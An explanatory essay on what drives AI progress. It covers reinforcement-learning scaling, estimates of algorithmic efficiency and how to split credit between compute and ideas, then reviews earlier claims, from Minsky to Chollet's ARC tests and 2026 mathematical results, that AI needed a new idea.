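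R<sub>0</sub> is the score before reinforcement learning and A is the ceiling. C<sub>mid</sub> is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the score climbs. The experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU is the kind of chip that trains most AI models). In one run of 100,000 GPU-hours, a curve fitted to the early stages closely matched the final score.

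Compute alone can't lift a model past the ceiling A, and Khatri and colleagues found that this ceiling differs between methods. Their own recipe combined existing methods. The starting model matters too. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), a larger model in the same experiments needed only a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute to match a smaller one. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), models with lower loss after pre-training scored higher after reinforcement learning. Compute spent on pre-training therefore also makes reinforcement learning more productive.

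When performance is well below its ceiling, each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly the same number of percentage points. The experiments in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fit this pattern closely, but forecasts based on it were reliable only up to about twice the compute already used. Forecasts for coding and planning tasks were even noisier. The pre-training scaling laws hold over a much wider range.

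In October 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord of Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative estimated how much compute it takes to raise a reasoning model's test score. He used charts that OpenAI had published for its models o1 and o3 on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students. For o1, 100 times more reinforcement-learning compute raised the score from about 33 to 66 percent. For o3, 10,000 times more raised it from about 26 to 88 percent. Ord concluded that going from 20 to 80 percent takes about 10,000 times the reinforcement-learning compute. Letting a finished model write longer answers achieved the same rise with only 100 times the compute per answer.

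The estimate is accurate to within a factor of ten at best. Read literally, the two charts show a gain of 15 to 17 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute, so going from 20 to 80 percent would take 4,000 to 7,500 times the compute. OpenAI had also removed the numbers from the compute axis of the o1 charts, and a single benchmark may not be typical.

Ord expected cheap gains from scaling up reinforcement learning to end soon after GPT-5 because of the rising cost. At first, reinforcement learning used so little compute that developers could multiply it by ten almost for free. Raising it from 1 to 10 percent of the pre-training compute adds about 9 percent to the total cost. Once it equals the pre-training compute, another tenfold increase multiplies the total cost by 5.5.

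Progress did not slow in 2026. *METR Time Horizons* (2026), a blog post, estimates that the length of the software tasks AI agents can finish has recently grown tenfold a year. The post considers two explanations. If reinforcement learning drove the growth, it probably can't continue for much more than a year. If Ord is right that longer answers drove it, progress should soon return to its pace before 2024. The growth in 2026 counts against predictions of an immediate slowdown, but it doesn't show which explanation is correct.

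### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Researchers calculate the yearly growth in effective compute by multiplying the growth in actual compute by the gain in efficiency. In an example from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, a developer who doubles its compute and halves the compute its methods need for the same performance has increased effective compute fourfold. It is hard to decide when two models perform equally well, especially when one is far more capable and no single test suits both.

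Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected more than 200 results on standard collections of text, from models published between 2012 and 2023. They started from Hoffmann's formula and replaced N and D with "effective" values that grow by a constant percentage each year:

N<sub>eff</sub> = N × e<sup>α′(Y − Y₀)</sup> and D<sub>eff</sub> = D × e<sup>β′(Y − Y₀)</sup>

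Y is the year of publication and Y₀ is a reference year. When the equation is fitted to the data, α′ and β′ account for the improvement that size and data don't explain. In the preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of nearly three each year.

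From 2014 to 2023 the savings in compute multiply to about 22,000-fold, while the compute actually used grew about a million-fold. Ho and colleagues also estimated how much each factor contributed to the improvement between pairs of models, by adding the factors to the older model in every possible order and averaging each one's effect. By this method, larger models and datasets account for 81 percent of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network to GPT-3, and for 60 to 95 percent across their comparisons.

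The figure of 22,000 is an extrapolation, and Ho and colleagues admit that nothing in the dataset shows a saving of even 10,000-fold. Newer models were also usually bigger, so the statistics can't cleanly separate the effect of better methods from that of greater size. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho identifies another weakness in the model, its assumption that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given date. Ho reports an argument by the economist Parker Whitfill that correcting this could reduce the estimated growth rate to as little as a ninth.

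Other estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, placed many benchmarks on one scale to compare models that had never taken the same test, and its main method gives about sixfold a year. Ho's best guess is about tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to 50-fold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tracks how quickly the least compute needed to reach each level of capability falls. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that the result is driven by a few inefficient models, such as Grok 3, whose developers made up for poor efficiency with enormous compute, so later models easily beat them on efficiency.

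### Which changes saved the compute

Experiments can test methods one at a time, which statistics on published models cannot. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) swapped single components of a small transformer for older ones and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the move to the transformer, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, compared with 21.7 when the separate savings were multiplied, because the improvements overlap.

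The 22,000-fold estimate therefore needed another explanation. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs, the recurrent networks that transformers replaced, at sizes up to 29 million parameters. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a loss of 3.4, and about 29 times less to reach the lower loss of 2.5. A transformer with the older components scaled almost exactly like a modern one.

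Extending these trends to the compute of 2023 gives the following savings.

| Change | Compute saved | Share of the total saving, by logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to an early transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Kaplan's proportions to Hoffmann's | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other changes tested or taken from the literature | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Together | 3,360-fold | 100% |

This contradicts the account by Genewein and colleagues, who attribute most of the progress to many small changes. But Ho points out that the conclusions extrapolate from experiments using at most about 10<sup>18</sup> operations to compute around 10<sup>23</sup>. A slightly different slope for the LSTM would change the estimate of 352 considerably, and researchers have spent far less effort tuning large LSTMs than large transformers. The total also falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5.

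Better data may fill part of that gap. Beren Millidge, in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, argues that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for the progress left after subtracting compute, because much of it comes from better training text. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), by Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han, tested this. For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han picked one published training recipe and one public collection of text. They trained small models on combinations of recipe and text, then scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With 10<sup>19</sup> operations, the newest text gave a 12-fold saving in compute compared with the oldest, and the newest recipe gave a 3.7-fold saving. The 2019 collection held pages Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, engineers were training classifiers to pick out the text that most improves a model.

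These models used about a ten-millionth of the compute of the largest training runs. Patel and Han suspect that carefully selecting training text matters less for large models, which have room for mediocre text. They also think the recipes shouldn't be measured by how much compute they save, because their main value was to make very large runs possible without training becoming unstable or memory running out.

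If better text does account for most of the saving, that gives the scaling view some support, because filtering text is ordinary engineering. But the supply of text is finite, and the experiment did not test whether model-generated text can extend it.

### Splitting the growth by logarithms

Suppose compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold. Effective compute then grows 12-fold. Because the factors multiply, the natural way to divide the credit is by logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition:

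compute's share = ln 4 / (ln 4 + ln 3) = 1.386 / 2.485 ≈ 56 percent

Dividing the credit by subtraction gives an answer that depends on which factor is counted first. If compute grows fourfold and efficiency threefold, the total rises from 1 to 12. Counted first, compute adds 3 and efficiency adds 8, so compute gets 27 percent of the credit. When efficiency is counted first, it adds 2 and compute adds 9, so compute gets 82 percent. Shares calculated from logarithms are the same in either order.

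It still depends heavily on the estimate of efficiency. The table keeps compute growth at fourfold.

| Estimate of efficiency growth | Growth a year | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, recipes and text together | 1.57-fold | 75% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | 65% |
| Ho and colleagues | 3-fold | 56% |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | 44% |
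| Epoch AI's best guess | 10-fold | 38% |
| MIRI's catch-up rate | 60-fold | 25% |

The rows measure somewhat different things, since some leave out post-training and some include better data. Still, a forecaster can attribute anywhere from a quarter to three-quarters of recent progress to compute, depending on which published figure they choose.

### Why the shares mislead

The savings from a better method depend on how much compute is used, so the 56 percent share doesn't show how fast progress would have been without new methods or without more compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer reduces the compute needed about 77-fold relative to the LSTM at 2017 compute levels, and several hundred-fold at 2023 levels. The idea was the same, but measured "algorithmic progress" kept rising because developers used it at a larger scale. At a fixed budget of 10<sup>16</sup> operations,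 the same researchers estimate that all the progress in methods over the decade might save only 20-fold.

Whether a measurement shows any progress can depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. The efficiency of the series grows by about 63 percent a year when compared with an LSTM, but it stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer, so its growth against that baseline is zero.

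Finding new methods also takes compute. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models to find a better balance between model size and training data. Small trials often mislead. Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale and fail at large scale. Other ideas help only above a certain model size. Training on human feedback and reasoning training would plausibly have done little for a model as small as GPT-2, so a laboratory that had stopped buying chips in 2019 might have thought of both and dropped them.

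New ideas also lead people to use more compute. Hoffmann and colleagues say that Kaplan's finding that performance improves predictably with size led to the race to build larger models. Part of the million-fold growth in compute therefore came from a research result, although the logarithmic split counts all of it as hardware and spending.

To weigh a forecast, it helps to look at cases where either computing power or ideas changed and the other did not. Ho notes that capabilities improved over the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute. One article listed under Epoch AI's *AI software progress* explains that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Another compares the gain from reasoning models to the gain from the transformer, at least on some benchmarks. These cases show that developers can, for a while,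 make large gains without larger training runs.

### A theory that made scaling cheaper

Theory can also make large models cheaper to train. Before a training run, engineers choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. A bad choice can ruin the run, and under the usual rules the best value changes with the size of the model. Testing many values on the largest model would require paying for many full-size runs.

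In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues solved much of this problem with mathematics Yang had developed for infinitely wide networks. They showed how to adjust each layer's starting weights and learning rate as the network widens, so that every layer keeps learning at a useful pace. The best settings then stay nearly the same across widths, so engineers can tune a small copy of the model and use those settings for the large one. They tested the method on translation, language-model pre-training and image classification.

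If training the small copy takes a thousandth of the computing power of a full-size run, 100 trials take a tenth of the computing power of one full-size run, instead of the 100 full-size runs needed without the method.

This is a theoretical advance in the strictest sense, since it began with mathematical understanding, and it made the existing approach more efficient. Someone who predicts that theory will matter may therefore be right even if AI doesn't need a new paradigm. But the theory can't be used to predict what a larger model will be able to do or whether it will reach a given milestone.

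### What the figures cannot show about future progress

Efficiency estimates compare the computing power used by two systems that perform equally well, so they can't be made for an ability that every system lacks. The breakthrough view holds that continual learning is such an ability. A record of falling compute requirements would not show that an idea was missing until someone found it. Loss has the same limit, because it measures how well a model predicts text, and the milestone is usually something else.

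The trends also depend on spending that can't grow at the present rate for long. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent just under $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of about $40 billion a year. Three more years of fourfold growth would take that to about $2.6 trillion a year.

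It is unclear whether efficiency will keep improving as quickly when spending slows. If most of the gains came from using a few ideas at growing scale, as Gundlach and colleagues argue, they should slow along with compute, but they might not if most came from better data. Ryan Greenblatt, whom Patel and Han quote, thinks automated researchers could make much of the progress that comes from better data by testing one dataset after another. Ho leans towards expecting compute to remain a bottleneck even once AI research is automated, but gives about a 15 percent chance that efficiency would then rise 100,000-fold within a year.

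Gundlach and colleagues conclude that future gains may depend on finding another change of architecture like the transformer, which accounts for most of their total, and this fits the breakthrough view. Their data also suggest why such a change might be hard to recognise. The transformer's advantage was modest in small experiments and grew with compute, and they raise the possibility that another method could do worse than the alternatives at small scale and better at large scale. A laboratory that screened ideas only with small experiments would reject such a method.

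## Earlier claims that AI needed a new idea

Critics have said since the 1960s that AI needs a new idea, so readers can check how earlier claims turned out. These critics usually argue that existing methods cannot get past some obstacle, then recommend a remedy, often from their own field. In most of the famous cases, the obstacle was real at the time, and researchers later got past it in a way the critic had not recommended.

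### Minsky and Papert on single-layer networks

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, an early neural network that adjusted its connections with experience. According to Transformer, the New York Times described it as the embryo of a computer that would walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT worked out what such a network can compute with only one layer of adjustable weights.

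A single unit multiplies the inputs x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> by weights w<sub>1</sub> and w<sub>2</sub>, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the sum is above a threshold t. The simplest function it cannot compute is "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1. To compute XOR, its weights and threshold would have to satisfy four conditions.

| x<sub>1</sub> | x<sub>2</sub> | Right output | Condition on the weights |
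|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ t |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w<sub>1</sub> > t |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w<sub>2</sub> > t |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub> ≤ t |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub> > 2t. Since t is at least 0, 2t is at least t, so the sum is above t, which contradicts the last condition. More training or more data can't help, because the right weights don't exist. Minsky and Papert proved more generally that a perceptron with any number of inputs needs at least one unit connected to all of them to tell whether an odd number are on.

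A second layer solves this problem. One hidden unit outputs 1 if x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> is above 0.5, so it detects when at least one input is active. Another outputs 1 if the sum is above 1.5, so it detects when both are active. The output unit subtracts the second unit's output from the first's and outputs 1 if the result is above 0.5.

Minsky and Papert knew that extra layers could do this, but they doubted that anyone would find a useful way to train them. They invited others to confirm or reject "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile". Training was difficult because Rosenblatt's learning rule corrects a unit by comparing its output with the right answer, and nobody knows in advance the right answer for a hidden unit. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed, on XOR and other problems, how well backpropagation works. It starts from the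 error at the output and calculates, layer by layer, how much each weight contributed to it. The method needs units whose output changes smoothly, because with a sharp threshold a small change to a weight usually has no effect on the output, so there is no way to tell which direction to adjust it. Paul Werbos had proposed backpropagation for neural networks in a 1974 thesis, but the idea went almost unused for a decade.

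The rest of the progress came from scale. AlexNet, the image network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, had about 60 million weights and learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs. The 1969 theorem still holds, but the judgement about extra layers was wrong, and getting past the obstacle took both a new training method and far more compute. Programs that manipulate symbols, the remedy Minsky favoured, played no part. Minsky was also not a neutral judge. Papert wrote in 1988 that the two of them had written the book partly because they saw money and effort going into network research they thought misguided.

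### Dreyfus on rule-based AI

By 1971, according to Transformer, hand-coded rules had prevailed over Rosenblatt's approach. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the rule-based approach, drawing on Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who had argued that people understand the world by acting in it with a body. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), written for RAND, and *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus argued that skilled people do not follow rules but see what matters in a situation. He held that no list of facts can replace this ability, because another fact is needed to determine when each one applies. A program with the rule "stop at a red light" needs an exception for a police officer waving cars through, then a way to tell an officer from a man in a blue coat, and so on without end.

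In 1965 Dreyfus wrote that no program could play even amateur chess, and in 1967 a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT beat him. Dreyfus objected that he had been describing the programs of 1965, not predicting the future. But he had also argued that good players "zero in" on promising moves in a way that counting out alternatives could not match, and Kasparov later lost to a machine that relied mainly on counting out alternatives.

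He was right about rules. In the 1970s, AI researchers asked doctors how they identify bacterial infections and turned the answers into a diagnostic program of several hundred if-then rules. As Transformer points out, the program left out whatever the doctors could not put into words. Companies sold many such "expert systems" in the 1980s, found them expensive to maintain, and had largely given up on them by the early 1990s. Researchers got past this problem by letting networks learn from examples, which can convey knowledge that nobody has stated.

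That change met Dreyfus's objection without giving the machine a body. In the 1992 edition of his book, he took neural networks seriously but doubted that one would generalise as people do unless it shared human needs and bodily experience. LLMs have neither, yet they handle ambiguity and relevance in language far better than any rule-based program did.

### Linguists and statistical language processing

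Speech recognition, one of Sutton's examples, also involved a dispute over whether a machine can handle language without grammar. In *Syntactic Structures* (1957), the linguist Noam Chomsky compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words in reverse order. He argued that neither sentence had ever occurred in English, so a statistical model would rule out both as equally remote from English, although any English speaker can tell that only the first is grammatical.

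Fernando Pereira tested this in 2000. He trained a small model on newspaper text that grouped words into 16 classes based on the words that appeared next to them, and predicted each word from the class of the previous one. Such a model can give a sensible probability to a pair of words that never occurred in its training text. It assigned the first sentence a probability about 200,000 times that of the second.

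Chomsky had a stronger argument. English lets speakers put one clause inside another to any depth, so words that depend on each other can be arbitrarily far apart. A model that uses only the previous two words cannot complete "The keys to the cabinet" correctly, because it has only "the cabinet" as input and predicts "is" instead of "are". This limitation follows mathematically from the model's short fixed window.

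From 1972 Frederick Jelinek, an information theorist, led a speech group at IBM that used such models anyway. Given a sound, the system looks for the words that make this product largest:

P(words | sound) ∝ P(sound | words) × P(words)

The first factor measures how well the words fit the sound, and the second measures how common the word sequence is in ordinary text. If a recording fits "wreck a nice beach" 1.5 times as well as "recognise speech", but "recognise speech" is 1,000 times as common in text, the product favours "recognise speech" by a factor of about 670. Jelinek famously remarked that recognition improved whenever a linguist left the group, though the remark survives in several versions.

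The same group then turned to translation, using the bilingual proceedings of the Canadian parliament to estimate how French words correspond to English ones. An anonymous referee rejected their 1988 conference paper with the comment "The crude force of computers is not science." Statistical systems nevertheless became the dominant approach to machine translation in the 2000s.

At an MIT symposium in 2011, Chomsky objected that statistical research on language treated approximating raw data as success without explaining anything. Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, replied in an essay that every major search engine and speech recogniser relied on trained probabilistic models, and that science has always valued accurate prediction as well as explanation. They were partly answering different questions, because Chomsky was talking about what would count as understanding language,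 which a working product does not settle.

The claim that machines needed grammar turned out to be wrong as a claim about engineering, but the obstacle behind it was real. More data alone did not enable the models Jelinek used to connect "keys" with "are". Recurrent networks, and then transformers, made this possible. In this case, a new idea from information theory, another from neural networks, and a great deal of text and compute did what linguists had expected a theory of grammar to do.

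### Pearl on cause and effect

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed much of the mathematics of causal reasoning. In *The Book of Why* (2018), written with Dana Mackenzie, he describes a ladder with three rungs: seeing patterns, predicting the result of an action, and working out what would have happened if things had been different. He called the achievements of deep learning "just curve fitting", still on the lowest rung, and wrote in a paper that year that such systems "cannot serve as the basis for strong AI". He proposed giving machines an explicit model of what causes what.

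A small example illustrates the theorem behind the argument. Suppose two lamps, A and B, are each on half the time and are in the same state 90 percent of the time. If A's switch also controls B, turning A on by hand gives a 90 percent chance that B lights up. If a hidden timer drives both, turning A on by hand does nothing to B, and the chance stays at 50 percent. Both setups produce the same observations, so a system that only observes can't tell which is true, however much data it has.

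Five years later, Emre Kıcıman, Robert Ness and colleagues tested LLMs in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023). GPT-4 picked the cause from a pair of variables, such as altitude and temperature, 97 percent of the time, and correctly answered 92 percent of questions about what would have happened if events had gone differently. They also found signs that the model had memorised some of the test material. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (2023), Zhijing Jin and colleagues told 17 models only which unnamed variables were correlated and asked what this implied about causes. The models did barely better than chance.

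The two results are consistent. Text contains the results of experiments as well as observations, so Pearl's theorem doesn't apply to a system that learns from it. Pearl made the same point in an interview in 2023. Agents can now also act and see what happens, which by Pearl's own account takes them to the second rung. The theorem still holds, but his conclusion about deep learning failed because it assumed that the systems would learn only from passive observation.

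### Marcus on deep learning's wall

Marcus, a cognitive scientist, criticises neural networks for lacking abilities that human minds have. His essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" appeared in the magazine Nautilus in March 2022. According to R&D World, he told an audience in 2025 that the essay had argued that scaling "was not a law of the universe" and would not solve the core problems, by which he means unreliable answers and failures outside the training data. He says he had described these problems as early as 1998. The essay proposes a hybrid system that joins neural networks to symbol manipulation, the explicit step-by-step operations of algebra and computer code.

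If the title meant that progress would stall, it was wrong within the year. ChatGPT came out that November and GPT-4 the following March, and capabilities have grown quickly since. Marcus also predicted that GPT-5 would disappoint, and R&D World notes the backlash at its launch. But GPT-5 was a poor test of his argument, because it was not a scaled-up GPT-4.5.

The claim about core problems has held up better. Models still make mistakes that a child would not, though much less often than they used to. Developers reduced these mistakes with bigger models, human feedback and reasoning training, so the improvement is not due to scaling alone or to a hybrid design.

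Marcus's remedy is the hardest part of his claim to judge. Leading models now write and run code, and the strongest results in mathematics depend on Lean, a symbolic program. A supporter of Marcus can call that a hybrid. But ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC tests, also examined how a 2026 model solved unfamiliar games. Its report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, found that the model wrote the game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track them. Marcus seems to have been right that symbols help, but a network learned to use them without engineers building them in.

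### Chollet's ARC puzzles

François Chollet, then a deep learning engineer at Google, argued in 2019 that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, and that a large enough model can do well on ordinary benchmarks through knowledge alone. His Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, now ARC-AGI) therefore tests systems with puzzles that require very little knowledge. A solver sees three to five pairs of small coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 82 approaches, reports Chollet's view that AGI will require different architectures rather than larger models.

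For five years, results on the ARC puzzles supported Chollet's view. By his account, scores rose from 0 percent for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5 percent for GPT-4o in 2024, despite an enormous increase in training compute. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model, scored 76 percent, and 88 percent with much more compute per puzzle. Vahdati and colleagues estimate that the 88 percent result cost about $4,500 per puzzle, and that a model with a similar score cost about $12 per puzzle a year later. They attribute the jump to more compute at the time of use rather than larger pre-training runs. ARC Prize (2025) considered reasoning systems an advance on par with the invention of LLMs, but still maintained that AGI needed new ideas.

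Chollet was right that scaling pre-training would not solve ARC-AGI-1. But the missing advance was a training method, not an architecture, and it appeared six months after he offered a prize for solving the test.

He and his colleagues then made two harder versions of the test. ARC-AGI-2 combines several rules in one puzzle. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and how to win by trial and error. The newest scores come from the ARC Prize leaderboard, except the figure for the standard set-up, which comes from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

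| Version | Released | An early score | Best score by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 98.5% (several models) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 24% (best competition entry, 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.37% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 100% with a provider adapter (GPT-6.2); 81.2% in the standard set-up (Claude Fable 5.2) |

The early ARC-AGI-3 score makes the result look worse than it was because of the scoring rule, which The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes. For each level, the organisers divide the number of actions a good human player needed by the number the model needed, and square the result. A model that solves a level in 100 actions where the human took 10 scores 1 percent.

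Scores also depend on the set-up. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. A provider adapter also preserves its reasoning between moves and condenses it when it gets long. ARC Prize measured GPT-6 Astra at 62.7 percent without the adapter and 99.9 percent with it. Both scores were far above the 7.8 percent that OpenAI's previous model had reached in July. OpenAI had complained about the standard set-up that month. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping and condensing the reasoning tripled that model's score. Part of the obstacle was therefore the software around the model.

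Another part of the gain may have come from practice. When Claude Opus 5 scored 30 percent in July, nearly four times the previous record, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* pointed out that Anthropic had developed it after the format became public and could have trained it on similar games. On a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning the gain was much smaller, and the model did worse than its predecessor in a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way, which is the weakness Chollet had described. However, scores have since risen above 30 percent, which weakens this evidence for his view.

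In February 2026, Vahdati and colleagues noted that every kind of system scored two to three times lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1, and inferred "fundamental limitations in compositional generalization", the ability to combine known rules in new ways. Ten months later, the best model's scores on the two versions differ by less than three points. Small systems have also improved, which suggests that ideas mattered along with size. The press release *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 competition with 91.25 percent on ARC-AGI-2, using open-source AI without internet access. The previous year's winner scored 24 percent under similar restrictions.

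ARC Prize is preparing ARC-AGI-4, due in early 2027. Faisal says it will test the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas and not just applying known ones. Each version of the benchmark has come with a claim that anyone could check, which is more than most critics of scaling have offered, and each claim failed faster than the one before. Chollet's critics could still call the new version moving the goalposts.

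### Original mathematics

The oldest claim in this record dates from 1843, when the mathematician Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's planned mechanical computer "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything". The modern version is that an LLM recombines its training text, so it can solve exercises but not find anything new. Mathematics is a good test of this, because no text contains the answer to a problem that has been open for decades, and others can check a proof.

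Three results from 2026 settle the question for mathematical proofs. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows more slowly than n raised to any fixed power above 1. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, The Decoder reported that month.

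The second is the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding yes-or-no values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every combination takes 2<sup>n</sup> steps. The hypothesis held that even for the fastest method, the exponent in the number of steps must grow in proportion to n. OpenAI refuted it in October with a method whose exponent grows more slowly, and Anthropic also refuted it with such a method. Anthropic reported that an internal Claude model had found the core of the company's algorithm without human input.

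The third is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a function closely tied to the prime numbers equals zero. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on November 20 in 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proves the hypothesis rather than a similar statement, and several independent programs had checked every step.

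Alpöge and Claude worked on the proof for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). He steered the search towards certain lines of attack, while Claude proposed and developed the arguments and did a growing share of the work. "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line," Alpöge wrote in a note quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He does not yet understand all of the proof.

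A sceptic can answer that length is a sign of exhaustive work rather than insight. According to Faisal, the ARC Prize team likewise takes the year's results to show that AI can work exhaustively through open problems once someone has stated them formally. Other evidence points to new ideas. Researchers had built many results on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so a system that only echoed the literature would have tried to prove it, not refute it. On December 4 OpenAI announced a disproof of the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions. Its model constructed infinitely many spaces that have the overall shape of a four-dimensional sphere but do not match the standard one smoothly. *OpenAI заявила об опровержении гипотезы Пуанкаре* (2026), from the Russian news site 72news.ru, reports that Ciprian Manolescu of Stanford, whose work the proof partly builds on, said it contains new ideas.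 Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), which covers the proofs of Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic relative of P versus NP, notes that many of November's results share a framework based on the geometry of tensors, the many-dimensional tables of numbers behind matrix multiplication. Because this framework keeps working on new problems, it looks more like a general tool than the result of a lucky search.

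The claim has become much narrower since Lovelace. Alexei Khokhlov, a physicist and member of the Russian Academy of Sciences, says in Nakanune.ru's *ИИ решил еще две важные математические задачи* (2026) that AI solves problems people have posed and does not yet formulate its own. That may be true, but it is harder to test than Lovelace's claim, because a computer cannot verify that a problem is good the way it can verify a proof.

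These results have shortened some forecasts, including Patel's. They are less clear as evidence about the two views. Claude is a general LLM, not a program for number theory, which fits the scaling view. But the training methods are secret, so outsiders can't tell how much came from compute and how much from new ideas.

### Simple pictures and consistent answers

One obstacle for AI remains among questions that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects 544 such questions, in groups of four close variants. One asks how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

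The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also measured how often a model gets all four variants of a question right on all four attempts, which takes 16 correct answers. The top five averaged 85.8 percent. If mistakes were independent, a model that is right 97 percent of the time would do this for only 0.97<sup>16</sup>, or 61 percent, of the groups. Mistakes therefore tend to cluster on the same questions and their variants. All five models could solve at least one variant in every group, so no task was wholly beyond them.

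Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate set of 2,876 questions about images, also finds that models are consistently weak on things that people see without effort. This counts against one form of scaling, since more compute at the time of use does little for a model that has misread the picture.

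The exam does not show that perception needs a theoretical advance. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong, so the exam exaggerates how often models fail at easy things in general. They do not claim that current methods can't solve it. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress over the previous six months, so the gap is closing.

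### What the cases have in common, and what they leave out

| Claim | Author's field | Outcome | What got past the obstacle | Was it the author's remedy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra layers are probably "sterile" (Minsky and Papert, 1969) | Symbolic AI and mathematics | Theorem on single layers holds; judgement on extra layers failed | New training method, then scale | No |
| Rules cannot capture skill (Dreyfus, 1965 and 1972) | Philosophy | Right about rules, wrong about chess | Learning from examples, scale; search in chess | No |
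| Statistics cannot capture grammar (Chomsky, 1957) | Linguistics | Failed as engineering | Probabilistic methods, new architectures, scale | No |
| Deep learning cannot reason about causes (Pearl, 2018) | Causal inference | Theorem holds; conclusion largely failed | Text that records what people know about causes, scale | No |
| Scaling will not solve the core problems (Marcus, 2022) | Cognitive science | No stall; some unreliability remains | Scale, human feedback, reasoning training | Partly |
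| Larger models will not solve ARC (Chollet, 2019) | Deep learning | Right about pre-training; models have now solved all three versions | Reasoning training, compute at the time of use | Partly |
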